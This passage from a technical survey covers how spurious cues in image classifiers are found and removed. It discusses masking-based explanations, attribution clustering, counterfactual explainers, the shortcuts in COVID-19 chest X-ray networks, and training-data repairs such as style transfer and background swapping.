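Another problem with the reply is that the masked pictures are still abnormal. A photograph with something in front of the cat's ear is ordinary, but ReX's explanations for ResNet-50 leave about 97% of the picture blank. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare networks, acknowledges that virtually every picture ReX creates lies outside the distribution of normal images. A network's response to a scrap of fur on black may therefore not show how it uses the same fur in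 a full photograph.

### What replaces the hidden pixels

Whether a set of pixels is sufficient depends on what replaces the other pixels. In the extreme case where the classifier gives the fully masked picture the same label as the original, the explanation is the empty set by definition.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) blurs the hidden areas and requires the remaining regions to produce at least 90% of the original score. Blurring makes the pictures look less strange, but Trędowicz and colleagues point out that it leaves clues about colour and texture. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" only if it receives a cow's head and something green. With a black mask, the explanation has to include some grass, but blurring keeps the surroundings green, so the head alone is enough. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the background doesn't matter. To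 reduce this problem, Trędowicz and colleagues replace part of the hidden area with a heavily distorted copy of the same picture.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) lets another photograph serve as the mask and defines explanations that must hold for more than one kind of masking. An auditor could use this to check whether the cow's head is still enough to produce the label when the rest of the image is replaced with black, sand or a city street.

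Formby and colleagues fill the hidden areas with random noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values as the picture. They train the classifier together with a second network that chooses what to hide, so the classifier's training data includes partly hidden pictures. This works for a new classifier but can't explain one already in use.

### Several explanations for one picture

One picture can have several sufficient sets of pixels. For a cat, Chockler and Halpern suggest the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. ReX found two sets in a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. The rear tyre was enough for ResNet-50 to output "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. ReX found four sets in a picture of a starfish. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) describes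 a method that moves a "spotlight" over ReX's responsibility map to find explanations in different places.

An explanation that contains only pixels from the object doesn't show that the classifier ignores the background. In one photograph, the cow's head alone might be enough for the classifier to label it "cow", and so might the pasture alone. A tool that stops at the first sufficient set of pixels could return the head, and the auditor would miss that the pasture is also sufficient.

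One remedy is to require pixels that are necessary as well as sufficient, meaning that masking them also changes the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* calls a minimal such set a complete explanation, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same idea for medical images. If either the head or the pasture is enough, masking only one leaves the label unchanged, so a complete explanation has to include both.

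An explanation of one network's prediction can't be used to explain another's. Trędowicz and colleagues found that different architectures often relied on different regions of the same picture, although the selected regions preserved the networks' outputs about equally well.

### A place is not a property

Even a correctly identified set of pixels shows only where the evidence for a label is. Suppose ReX marks a patch of fur along a cat's back. The classifier could depend on the fur's colour, its texture or the outline of the back, and masking the patch removes all three at once. Changing each one separately within the patch would show which ones the classifier depends on.

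| The classifier depends on | Change the fur's colour | Smooth away the hairs | Redraw the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Label changes | Label stays | Label stays |
| Texture | Label stays | Label changes | Label stays |
| Outline | Label stays | Label stays | Label changes |

For the network trained on dark cats and light dogs, a map that highlighted the fur would look reassuring because the fur belongs to the animal, but the network was using the fur's colour, an invalid cue. With the traffic signs, by contrast, pixels outside the object can be important because of a valid cue, the shape of the sign.

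Some cues, such as a picture's overall lightness, are not located in any one region, so a heat map cannot mark them. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the label. Instead of using a heat map, the researchers measured the importance of the lightness channel. This measure again depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and hardly at all on how the networks had been trained.

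A prediction can also depend on the absence of something from the image. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumour". They argue that existing tools can't explain this label because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain and no pixel ranks above the others. As an explanation, they suggest a set of healthy pixels across the brain, spaced too closely for the smallest tumour to fit between them.

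The same difficulty arises when the shortcut is missing from the test picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows with pictures in which a red patch accompanied sheep. The network classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the patch because the test picture didn't contain one. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error to the most influential training picture, a sheep, and mapping which of its pixels had influenced the prediction.

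## Finding cues nobody has named

The researchers who traced a sheep's wrong label to a red patch started from a known error. An auditor often has no such error to start from, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still label nearly every test picture correctly. The auditor then has to search many pictures for a cue that isn't on any list. To do this, the auditor can group the classifier's attribution maps, inspect the features inside the network, or generate changes that flip the label and count what changed.

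### Grouping attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) because nobody can study thousands of attribution maps one by one. It takes all the pictures of one class and works as follows:

1. Draw an attribution map for each picture.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide the maps into clusters with few links between them.
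4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers computed from the links. If four groups of maps are almost unconnected, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, as in 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40.
5. Look at some pictures and maps from each cluster.

For the Fisher vector classifier that used the source tag, the horse pictures fell into four clusters. In one, the importance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The tag produced the other two, one for portrait and one for landscape pictures, because its position depends on the format.

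The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that SpRAy finds cues people miss. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and noticed nothing odd about aeroplanes. The eigenvalues then indicated unusually distinct clusters, and in one cluster the important pixels lay along the picture's border. The network accepts only square pictures, so software pads the margins, and the padding around an aeroplane is usually plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the padding.

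*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a follow-up, helps people spot small groups of maps by plotting each map as a point on a plane. But Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, object that SpRAy depends on a cue appearing in consistent positions. A watermark that can appear anywhere might not form a cluster. Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with very rare combinations of cue and label. Attribution maps also tend to highlight conspicuous marks whether or not the network relies on them, so a distinct cluster can form around a mark that hardly affects the predictions.

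### Features inside the network

The last layer before a ResNet-50's output has 2,048 neurons, and the score for each label is a weighted sum of their activity. If a neuron that responds to water has a large weight for "drake" (a male duck), water may be raising the score for drakes.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for such neurons in a ResNet-50. They chose an adversarially trained one because neurons in these networks often respond to patterns people can recognise. They calculated a neuron's importance for a class by multiplying its weight for that class by its average activity over the images the network assigned to it. They took the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 neuron-class pairs.

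For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heat maps of those pictures, and copies altered to increase the neuron's activity. They judged whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority placed it outside the main object in 160 pairs, across 93 classes. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, they did so for all five neurons.

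The workers had judged each neuron from only five pictures, so Singla and Feizi collected the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most and asked workers whether the top five and bottom five showed the same pattern. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers said they did.

They then added noise to the regions the neurons had marked and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. It recognised 95.4% of the drakes in clean pictures. Noise on any of the patterns outside the bird, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. This intervention shows that a cue found in one network can matter in another. But noise adds a strange texture as well as obscuring the water, and that texture may have caused part of the drop.

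Singla and Feizi call a feature spurious if it tends to accompany the object but is not part of it. This definition would include the leaf litter around a mushroom, so the auditor still has to decide which of the 160 features are valid cues.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for a narrower category. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. Their method starts by multiplying each neuron's activity by its weight for the class, which splits the score into 2,048 contributions. Some of these rise and fall together, for example whenever a hummingbird picture includes a bird feeder. Principal component analysis finds such joint variation across the training pictures of the class and rewrites the score as

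score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x),

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l for picture x. For hummingbirds, the second component corresponds to feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the training pictures.

To find components that might be harmful, the researchers started from a plain grey picture and altered it to increase one component at a time. If the result shows a feeder without a bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", then the feeder alone is probably enough to produce the label. For each class, they did this for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten that gave the most confident predictions. One researcher then inspected the generated pictures, along with training pictures and heat maps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. This produced 337 candidates, and 322 of them, in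 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

The researchers next sorted nine million pictures by the relevant component to find real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four networks gave the label "hummingbird" to feeders without birds and "freight car" to graffiti without trains. Some of the feeders had a bee on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from such photographs, with 75 for each of 100 features. A network's score is the probability that it rates a random picture of the real object higher for the label than a random picture with only the feature, averaged over all features. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a larger CNN, scored 0.803 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that has separate classes for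 some of the misleading features, including bird feeders.

These scores do not measure how often the networks fail in ordinary use, because a picture entered the set only if at least two of four chosen networks had given it the wrong label. The photographs can also contain other cues, such as the red flowers in many of the hummingbird pictures. An intervention inside the network gives more direct evidence. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the harmful components' positive contributions from the ResNet-50's class scores, its result rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

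When extended to all of ImageNet, the Salient ImageNet approach reportedly found more spurious features (630 in 357 classes) than the method based on principal components, but it used looser criteria and missed the bird feeder as a cue for hummingbirds. Its five most important neurons for hummingbirds all responded to similar pictures. Principal components have to differ from one another, so they cover more of the variety within a class.

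### When a direction tracks the wrong concept

In these searches, people look at a feature and then name it. Tests such as TCAV start with a named concept. Researchers usually find the concept's direction inside the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the network's activity on pictures with the concept from its activity on pictures without it. They often take high accuracy as a sign that the probe has found the concept.

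In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show why this is unsafe. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as "horse", on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly marked as containing a horse. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other pictures without horses, so it never saw a horse during training. They then tested both probes on new pictures with and without horses.

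Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate and the probes trained without the concept were 74% accurate, against 50% for guessing. The directions from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Much of what an ordinary probe detects is therefore something other than the concept, though not necessarily background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it, and the false alarms for "horse" could include cows, which also have four legs and a hide. Either way, an auditor who finds that a classifier is sensitive to the "horse" direction can't conclude that the classifier responds to horses. The auditor could check the probe on harder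 cases, such as stables without horses and horses on a beach.

### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explainer works without a list of concepts. Given a picture x and a different label y′, it searches for a new picture x′ that minimises

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ × distance(x, x′),

while keeping x′ realistic. The loss is small when the classifier f gives x′ the label y′. The distance keeps x′ close to the original, and the number λ sets how much closeness matters. If the easiest way to turn "dog" into "cat" is to darken the fur, the auditor has found a cue without having suspected it.

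If the pictures don't have to be realistic, the same search usually produces an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that flips the label. The pattern is invisible or looks like faint noise, so it doesn't reveal a cue that anyone could name. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* by adding noise to each candidate picture and removing it with a diffusion model before the classifier receives the picture. This filters out the fine patterns, so the search has to change something larger.

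Searches of this kind are slow because they work backwards through the diffusion model many times for each picture. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a single step. Its method, DiDAE, uses a pretrained network such as CLIP to turn the picture into a vector. It then moves the vector along one direction from a "dictionary", which ideally has one direction for each property. It moves the vector forwards or backwards, whichever should flip the label, as far as the vectors of real pictures extend. A diffusion model then turns the result back into a picture.

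One experiment compared DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the slower methods tested, on a classifier for blond hair. In the classifier's training pictures, hair colour matched the person's sex 98% of the time.

| Measure | DiDAE | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of flips that carry over to another classifier | 58.9% | 96.5% |
| Diversity of the changes (out of 100) | 71.8 | 22.8 |
| Pictures per second | 14.3 | 0.02 |

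SCE's higher flip rate overstates how useful its explanations are, because some of its edits cover the face with masks and textures that correspond to no recognisable property. Such patterns can fool several classifiers at once. The flip rate alone doesn't separate these edits from useful explanations, so someone has to inspect the images.

DiDAE can also search a whole dictionary for the directions that one classifier uses. Bender and colleagues tried this with a public dictionary of 6,144 directions and a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The direction that flipped the most predictions changed the body of the car. Railway tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti came next. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the graffiti cue by a different method, but the tracks were a new discovery. The track edits often rebuilt the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so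 they don't isolate the effect of the tracks. The classifier also made only two errors on 45 test photographs with tracks.

### Counting what flips the label

One counterfactual picture explains one prediction, and a cue might matter in only a few pictures. Hinns and Martens therefore combine the results for many pictures in a counterfactual frequency table. Software divides each picture into named segments, such as "grass" or "person". It edits one segment at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or filling it with generated content, and runs the classifier again. The entry for a name l is

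CoF(l) = number of segments named l whose edit changed the predicted label.

In the simplest test, each of the ten handwritten digits had its own background colour in the training pictures. For every digit, the background accounted for 100% of the label changes.

The raw count favours segments that appear often. Suppose sky appears in 90 pictures and editing it flips the label in nine of them, while a watermark appears in ten pictures and editing it flips the label in eight. Sky comes first in the table, although editing the watermark is eight times as likely to flip the label. Dividing each segment's count by the number of pictures in which it was edited would correct this.

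The method's advantage over SpRAy is that it does not depend on where a cue appears, but the software must have a name for the cue. One widely used set of 133 segment names does not include "watermark". The method can also miss a cue that the chosen edit barely changes. Blurring has little effect on still water, for example, so a classifier could depend on the water without producing an entry in the table.

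### Should an explainer change invalid cues?

Qiao and colleagues want explanations that change only features causally related to the label. They argue that changing a spurious feature rarely gives meaningful or actionable information, even if the classifier relies on it. Their method estimates the spurious part of the network's internal representation, trains a second classifier to predict the label from that part, and penalises edits that change the second classifier's output.

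*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, by contrast, argues that if a small change with no medical meaning switches the classifier's label from "healthy" to "diseased", an auditor needs to see that change. It also argues that a realistic picture of a disease may hide the evidence that the classifier uses.

For finding unnamed cues, the second position is much stronger. An explainer that held fur colour fixed might turn a dark cat into a dog by reshaping its muzzle, and the auditor would not learn that the network relies on colour. Restricting the changes makes more sense if the question is what would have to be different in the world for the label to change. For example, a patient gains nothing from learning that a different marker on the X-ray would have changed the diagnosis.

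The restriction also requires someone to decide in advance which cues are valid. In an example about traffic signs, Qiao and colleagues treat a sign's shape as spurious and its content as causal. But stop signs are octagonal in many countries so that drivers can recognise them by shape. Their method also assumes that causal and spurious factors are independent, but shortcuts arise when the two are correlated in the training pictures.

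The medical method avoids image generators because a generator's biases could be mistaken for the classifier's. It starts with a picture that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar picture labelled diseased. ReX, the tool that finds sufficient sets of pixels, has already extracted the pixels that explain the diseased label. The method places a small rectangle at the same position on the healthy picture and shifts the values inside it step by step towards those of the extracted pixels. If the label doesn't change, the method repeats this with a larger rectangle.

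The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. It changed the labels of 85% of the scans while keeping LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, within 0.25, and 67% of the skin lesion pictures with a looser limit of 0.48. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, also changed most of the labels, but its pictures differed much more from the originals. They were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned one standard transformation.

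The rectangles copy pixel values but not their arrangement, so they mainly test whether brightness or colour alone can change the label. They can't show whether the classifier also uses a tumour's texture or outline. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

### From suspicion to confirmation on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested one set of suspected cues with an intervention. Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. But the positive X-rays in their training data came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

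DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays taken mostly from figures in publications and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish X-rays.

The researchers checked two other possible causes of the drop. One was the size of the network, but simpler networks did no better. The other was a difference in labels. Published figures probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

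Attribution maps then suggested specific cues. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained GANs to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The GANs changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the edges of the image.

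The GANs learned from the two collections, not from the classifiers, so their edits revealed cues that a classifier could use. The classifiers usually gave the translated X-rays the opposite label, so they must have used some of what had changed. But the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so the test could not separate their effects.

To test the markers alone, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Adding the kind of marker common in positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so cutting and pasting could not explain the result. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the X-ray, where a different patient position would put it, also raised the predicted odds.

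DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is an inference, because the swaps measured changes in predicted odds, not each cue's contribution to accuracy. They also warn that good results at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from either source, and if more men than women test positive in both places, that shortcut would also work on the external test.

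*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data before anyone audits a classifier. It uses networks that are each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, and checks whether they can separate positive from negative X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This does not show whether a classifier trained on COVIDx uses those differences.

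A cue found by any of these searches is therefore a hypothesis until an intervention on the classifier confirms it. Bender and colleagues compared predicted and confirmed label flips for a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats in which they had planted a shortcut based on water jets. A simplified copy of the classifier predicted that changing the water-jet direction would flip 444 labels and that changing a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would flip 309, the second-highest number. They then generated the pictures, ran the real classifier on them and checked that the intended feature had changed. This confirmed 92 of the water-jet flips but only four of the "hertfordshire" flips.

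## Breaking the correlation in the training images

Once an intervention has confirmed that a classifier uses an invalid cue, its developers can change the training pictures so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the invented collection of 100 cows and camels, the background matched the animal in 95 photographs. Suppose a developer cuts out every animal and pastes it once onto grass and once onto sand. In the resulting 200 pictures, the background rule is right half the time and the shape rule is still right 85% of the time. Training now favours shape because the shape rule is more accurate by 35 percentage points, whereas the background rule was more accurate by ten points in the original photographs.

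The developer could also keep the 100 originals and add one copy of each with a random background. The background rule would then be right on about 145 of the 200 pictures, or 72.5%. Shape is again the better cue, but the background remains informative, so a classifier may still give it some weight.

### Why an edit can stand in for an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain the repair with the common-cause graph for cows and camels, in which the region affects both the landscape and the animal. Physically moving a cow to a desert would cut the arrow from region to landscape, but it is too late to do this for photographs that already exist. Editing them is a substitute if

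edit(picture(s, a)) = picture(do(s), a),

where s stands for the features that come from the scene, such as the colours of the ground, and a for those that come from the animal. In other words, editing the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the scene before taking it.

Ilse and colleagues admit that developers usually can't check this condition. An edit may leave some of the scene's features unchanged or damage some of the animal's. They argue that such an edit can still help if it weakens the misleading cue more than the valid ones.

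Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for regression in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025). An edit that leaves the true outcome unchanged acts like an intervention, but it reduces the bias only if it changes the spurious features. For example, rotating photographs of cats and dogs doesn't change which animal they show, but it also leaves any correlation between dark fur and cats in place.

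### Repainting the textures

Geirhos and colleagues applied this idea to texture by restyling all of ImageNet. They gave each photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept its label. Two photographs of lemurs, for example, keep the animals' outlines but take on the brushstrokes of different paintings. Texture is therefore a poor predictor of the label in the new collection, Stylized-ImageNet. The researchers used a different style-transfer technique from the one behind their test hybrids, so a network could not do well on the hybrids just by learning the traces that one technique leaves.

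To check that the repainting had removed the texture cue, they trained the network limited to 9 by 9 patches on the repainted pictures. The right label was among its top five answers for only 10% of them, compared with 70% for ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79% by the same measure. Its shape bias on the hybrids was 81%, compared with 22% after standard training.

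The table shows how training on different mixtures of images affected ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The last column shows how well a detector built on each network located objects in PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

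Training only on repainted pictures lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The last recipe avoided this loss and improved detection by more than four points, although its extra round of training could explain part of the gain.

The network trained only on repainted pictures also outperformed the standard one on almost every distortion, including noise and low contrast, although its training images had none of these distortions. Blur was the exception, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges. On ImageNet-C, a test with 15 kinds of corruption such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, training on both repainted and ordinary pictures reduced the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

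### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

Repainting randomises texture but gives the developer no control over the background. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a system that controls shape, texture and background separately. Each has its own generator, which receives a label and some random numbers:

- The shape generator produces a mask m, with values close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
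- The texture generator produces a picture f filled with the object's surface. It learns to imitate a grid of patches cut from where the mask places the object.
- The background generator produces a scene b without the object. A network that detects conspicuous objects scores its output, and training lowers that score until the object has disappeared.

A fixed formula combines the three pictures, pixel by pixel:

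x = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

Three generators produce a shape mask, a texture and a background. The combined image shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0. During training, all three generators receive the same label, and the combined image has to resemble the output of an existing image generator for that label. After training, each generator can receive a different label. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this allows a billion combinations, such as a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct.

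Sauer and Geiger then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. The classifier has one shared network with three output layers, or heads. The shape head learns to predict the label given to the shape generator, and the other two heads do the same for texture and background. The three labels are independent in the generated images, so texture and background don't help the shape head predict its label. The classifier averages the heads' log-probabilities to make its final prediction.

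The experiments on handwritten digits used a simpler version with a single head for shape. The colour or texture of the digits matched the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so only shape predicted the label in the test pictures. The table shows test accuracy; random guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures | Coloured digits | Coloured digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits on textured backgrounds |
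|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated pictures | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and recombined pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The middle row is a control. Generated pictures that preserve the correlation hardly help, so the gain comes from breaking the correlation rather than from having more pictures.

The results on ImageNet were more modest. The shape head had a shape bias of 55%, compared with 17% for the texture head and 23% for the background head, and the combined classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. On the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues, the accuracy gap between scenery from the right class and scenery from a random class shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points. Most of that change came from lower accuracy with the right scenery (86.2% to 83.4%), and the rest from higher accuracy with random scenery (78.9% to 80.1%).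 The classifier used the background less, but only partly made up for it by using the object better.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) found that the original paper's main claims largely hold. They ran most experiments only once and used a much smaller version of ImageNet. They described the ImageNet combinations as "highly unrealistic", though the shape, texture and background are easy to recognise.

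### Swapping backgrounds automatically

If the background is the only problem, a developer can keep real objects and real scenes and just recombine them. The difficulty is cutting out thousands of objects. AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, needs hand-made masks for only a few hundred pictures:

1. Divide each of these pictures into a grid, such as 16 by 16 squares, and mark the squares that contain the object.
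2. Train a small network on these pictures to find the object's squares, and run it on the whole training set.
3. Cut out the objects and fill the holes in the backgrounds with an image generator.
4. Resize, shift and rotate each object a little and paste it onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class.
5. Train the classifier on the new pictures.

For Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, 287 marked pictures were enough for a training set of 4,795. In the hardest version of this test, the researchers removed all 240 training pictures in which bird and scene didn't match. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and background where the classifier does worst. The dog and vehicle pictures come from image generators.

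| Training of ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, no mismatches in training | Dog breeds, easy test | Dog breeds, hard test | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.4% | 89.1% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Heavy general-purpose editing | 15.9% | 31.6% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2% | 88.9% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

AutoBackSwap helped most where the training pictures contained no exceptions to the correlation. It brought no gain in the easy dog test, where a tenth of the training pictures showed the breeds against a shared background, which already weakened the correlation.

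The training in the middle row blended pictures, pasted in pieces of other pictures and altered colours. It did worse than standard training on every test in the table, which supports the point that an edit has to act on the right cue. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that this training strengthened the reliance on backgrounds, but they did not test this.

Large pretrained models do not remove the need for the repair. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background. But on the dog breeds, CLIP beat AutoBackSwap in several tests, including the hard one (79.9%).

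### A teacher who judges each change

The methods so far require someone to name the cue in advance. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead starts from the changes that flip a classifier's label. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe it as a loop:

1. Take a training picture and generate a similar one to which the classifier gives a different label. The generator is SCE, the slower of the two explainers compared earlier on blond hair.
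2. Show both pictures to a teacher, who judges whether the feature that determines the label has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the new picture to the training set with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and start again.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair has learned from pictures with very few blond men. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman to make the classifier output "not blond", it may give her a man's face and leave her hair unchanged. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the picture "blond" and it enters the training set. The loop thus adds the pictures of blond men that the collection lacked, and the teacher only has to recognize blond hair.

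Developers can't use ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop, because the validation pictures usually contain the same correlation. Bender and colleagues instead use the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real label changes. This share rises as the classifier comes to depend on the right feature.

CFKD was tested on five datasets, with 1,000 training images in the first four. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and misleading cue.

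| What determines the label | Misleading cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Cell layers around an egg cell | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The last row comes from tests of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. Biologists classify follicles as "primordial" or "growing" by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. This correlation comes from biology rather than from how the images were taken. A classifier that relied on size could still make a toxicity test misleading if a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage.

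Most of these results depend on using a second network as the teacher, trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Feedback from human teachers also improved the classifier, and that experiment is more relevant to practice, but it covered only the simple squares. When a teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgements and not from the additional pictures.

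### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

Repainting the training images makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces. Either effect could explain why networks trained on repainted images are more robust to snow and noise, an improvement that Geirhos and colleagues attributed to greater use of shape.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two. They trained ResNet-18s on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and one of several kinds of altered picture. One kind was the edge map, a black-and-white drawing of the contours that preserves shape and removes texture without adding variety of style. They counted shape and texture answers on 100 hybrids and measured average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption. All the networks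 were about 87% accurate on clean photographs.

| Pictures added to the training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on repainted photographs, but it did not improve robustness. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered pictures. All three networks trained with repainted pictures did better on corrupted pictures than the two trained without them. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the networks robust and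 that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

The original results fit this reading. According to Sauer and Geiger, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures has a shape bias of only 35%, yet this was the mixture that reduced the error on ImageNet-C.

In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and used repainted pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale its internal signals. This raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, so the network had already learned features related to shape but had given them little weight.

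Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a link between shape bias and generalisation across 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Shape bias fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose. Among the networks trained against adversarial attacks, those with a shape bias near 50% were best at classifying sketches and paintings and at resisting attacks. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate link with accuracy on sketches and paintings and no clear link with the other tests. These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks all came from nearly the same recipe, so the study can't exclude a causal effect, but it shows that shape bias is a poor predictor of how well a network generalises.

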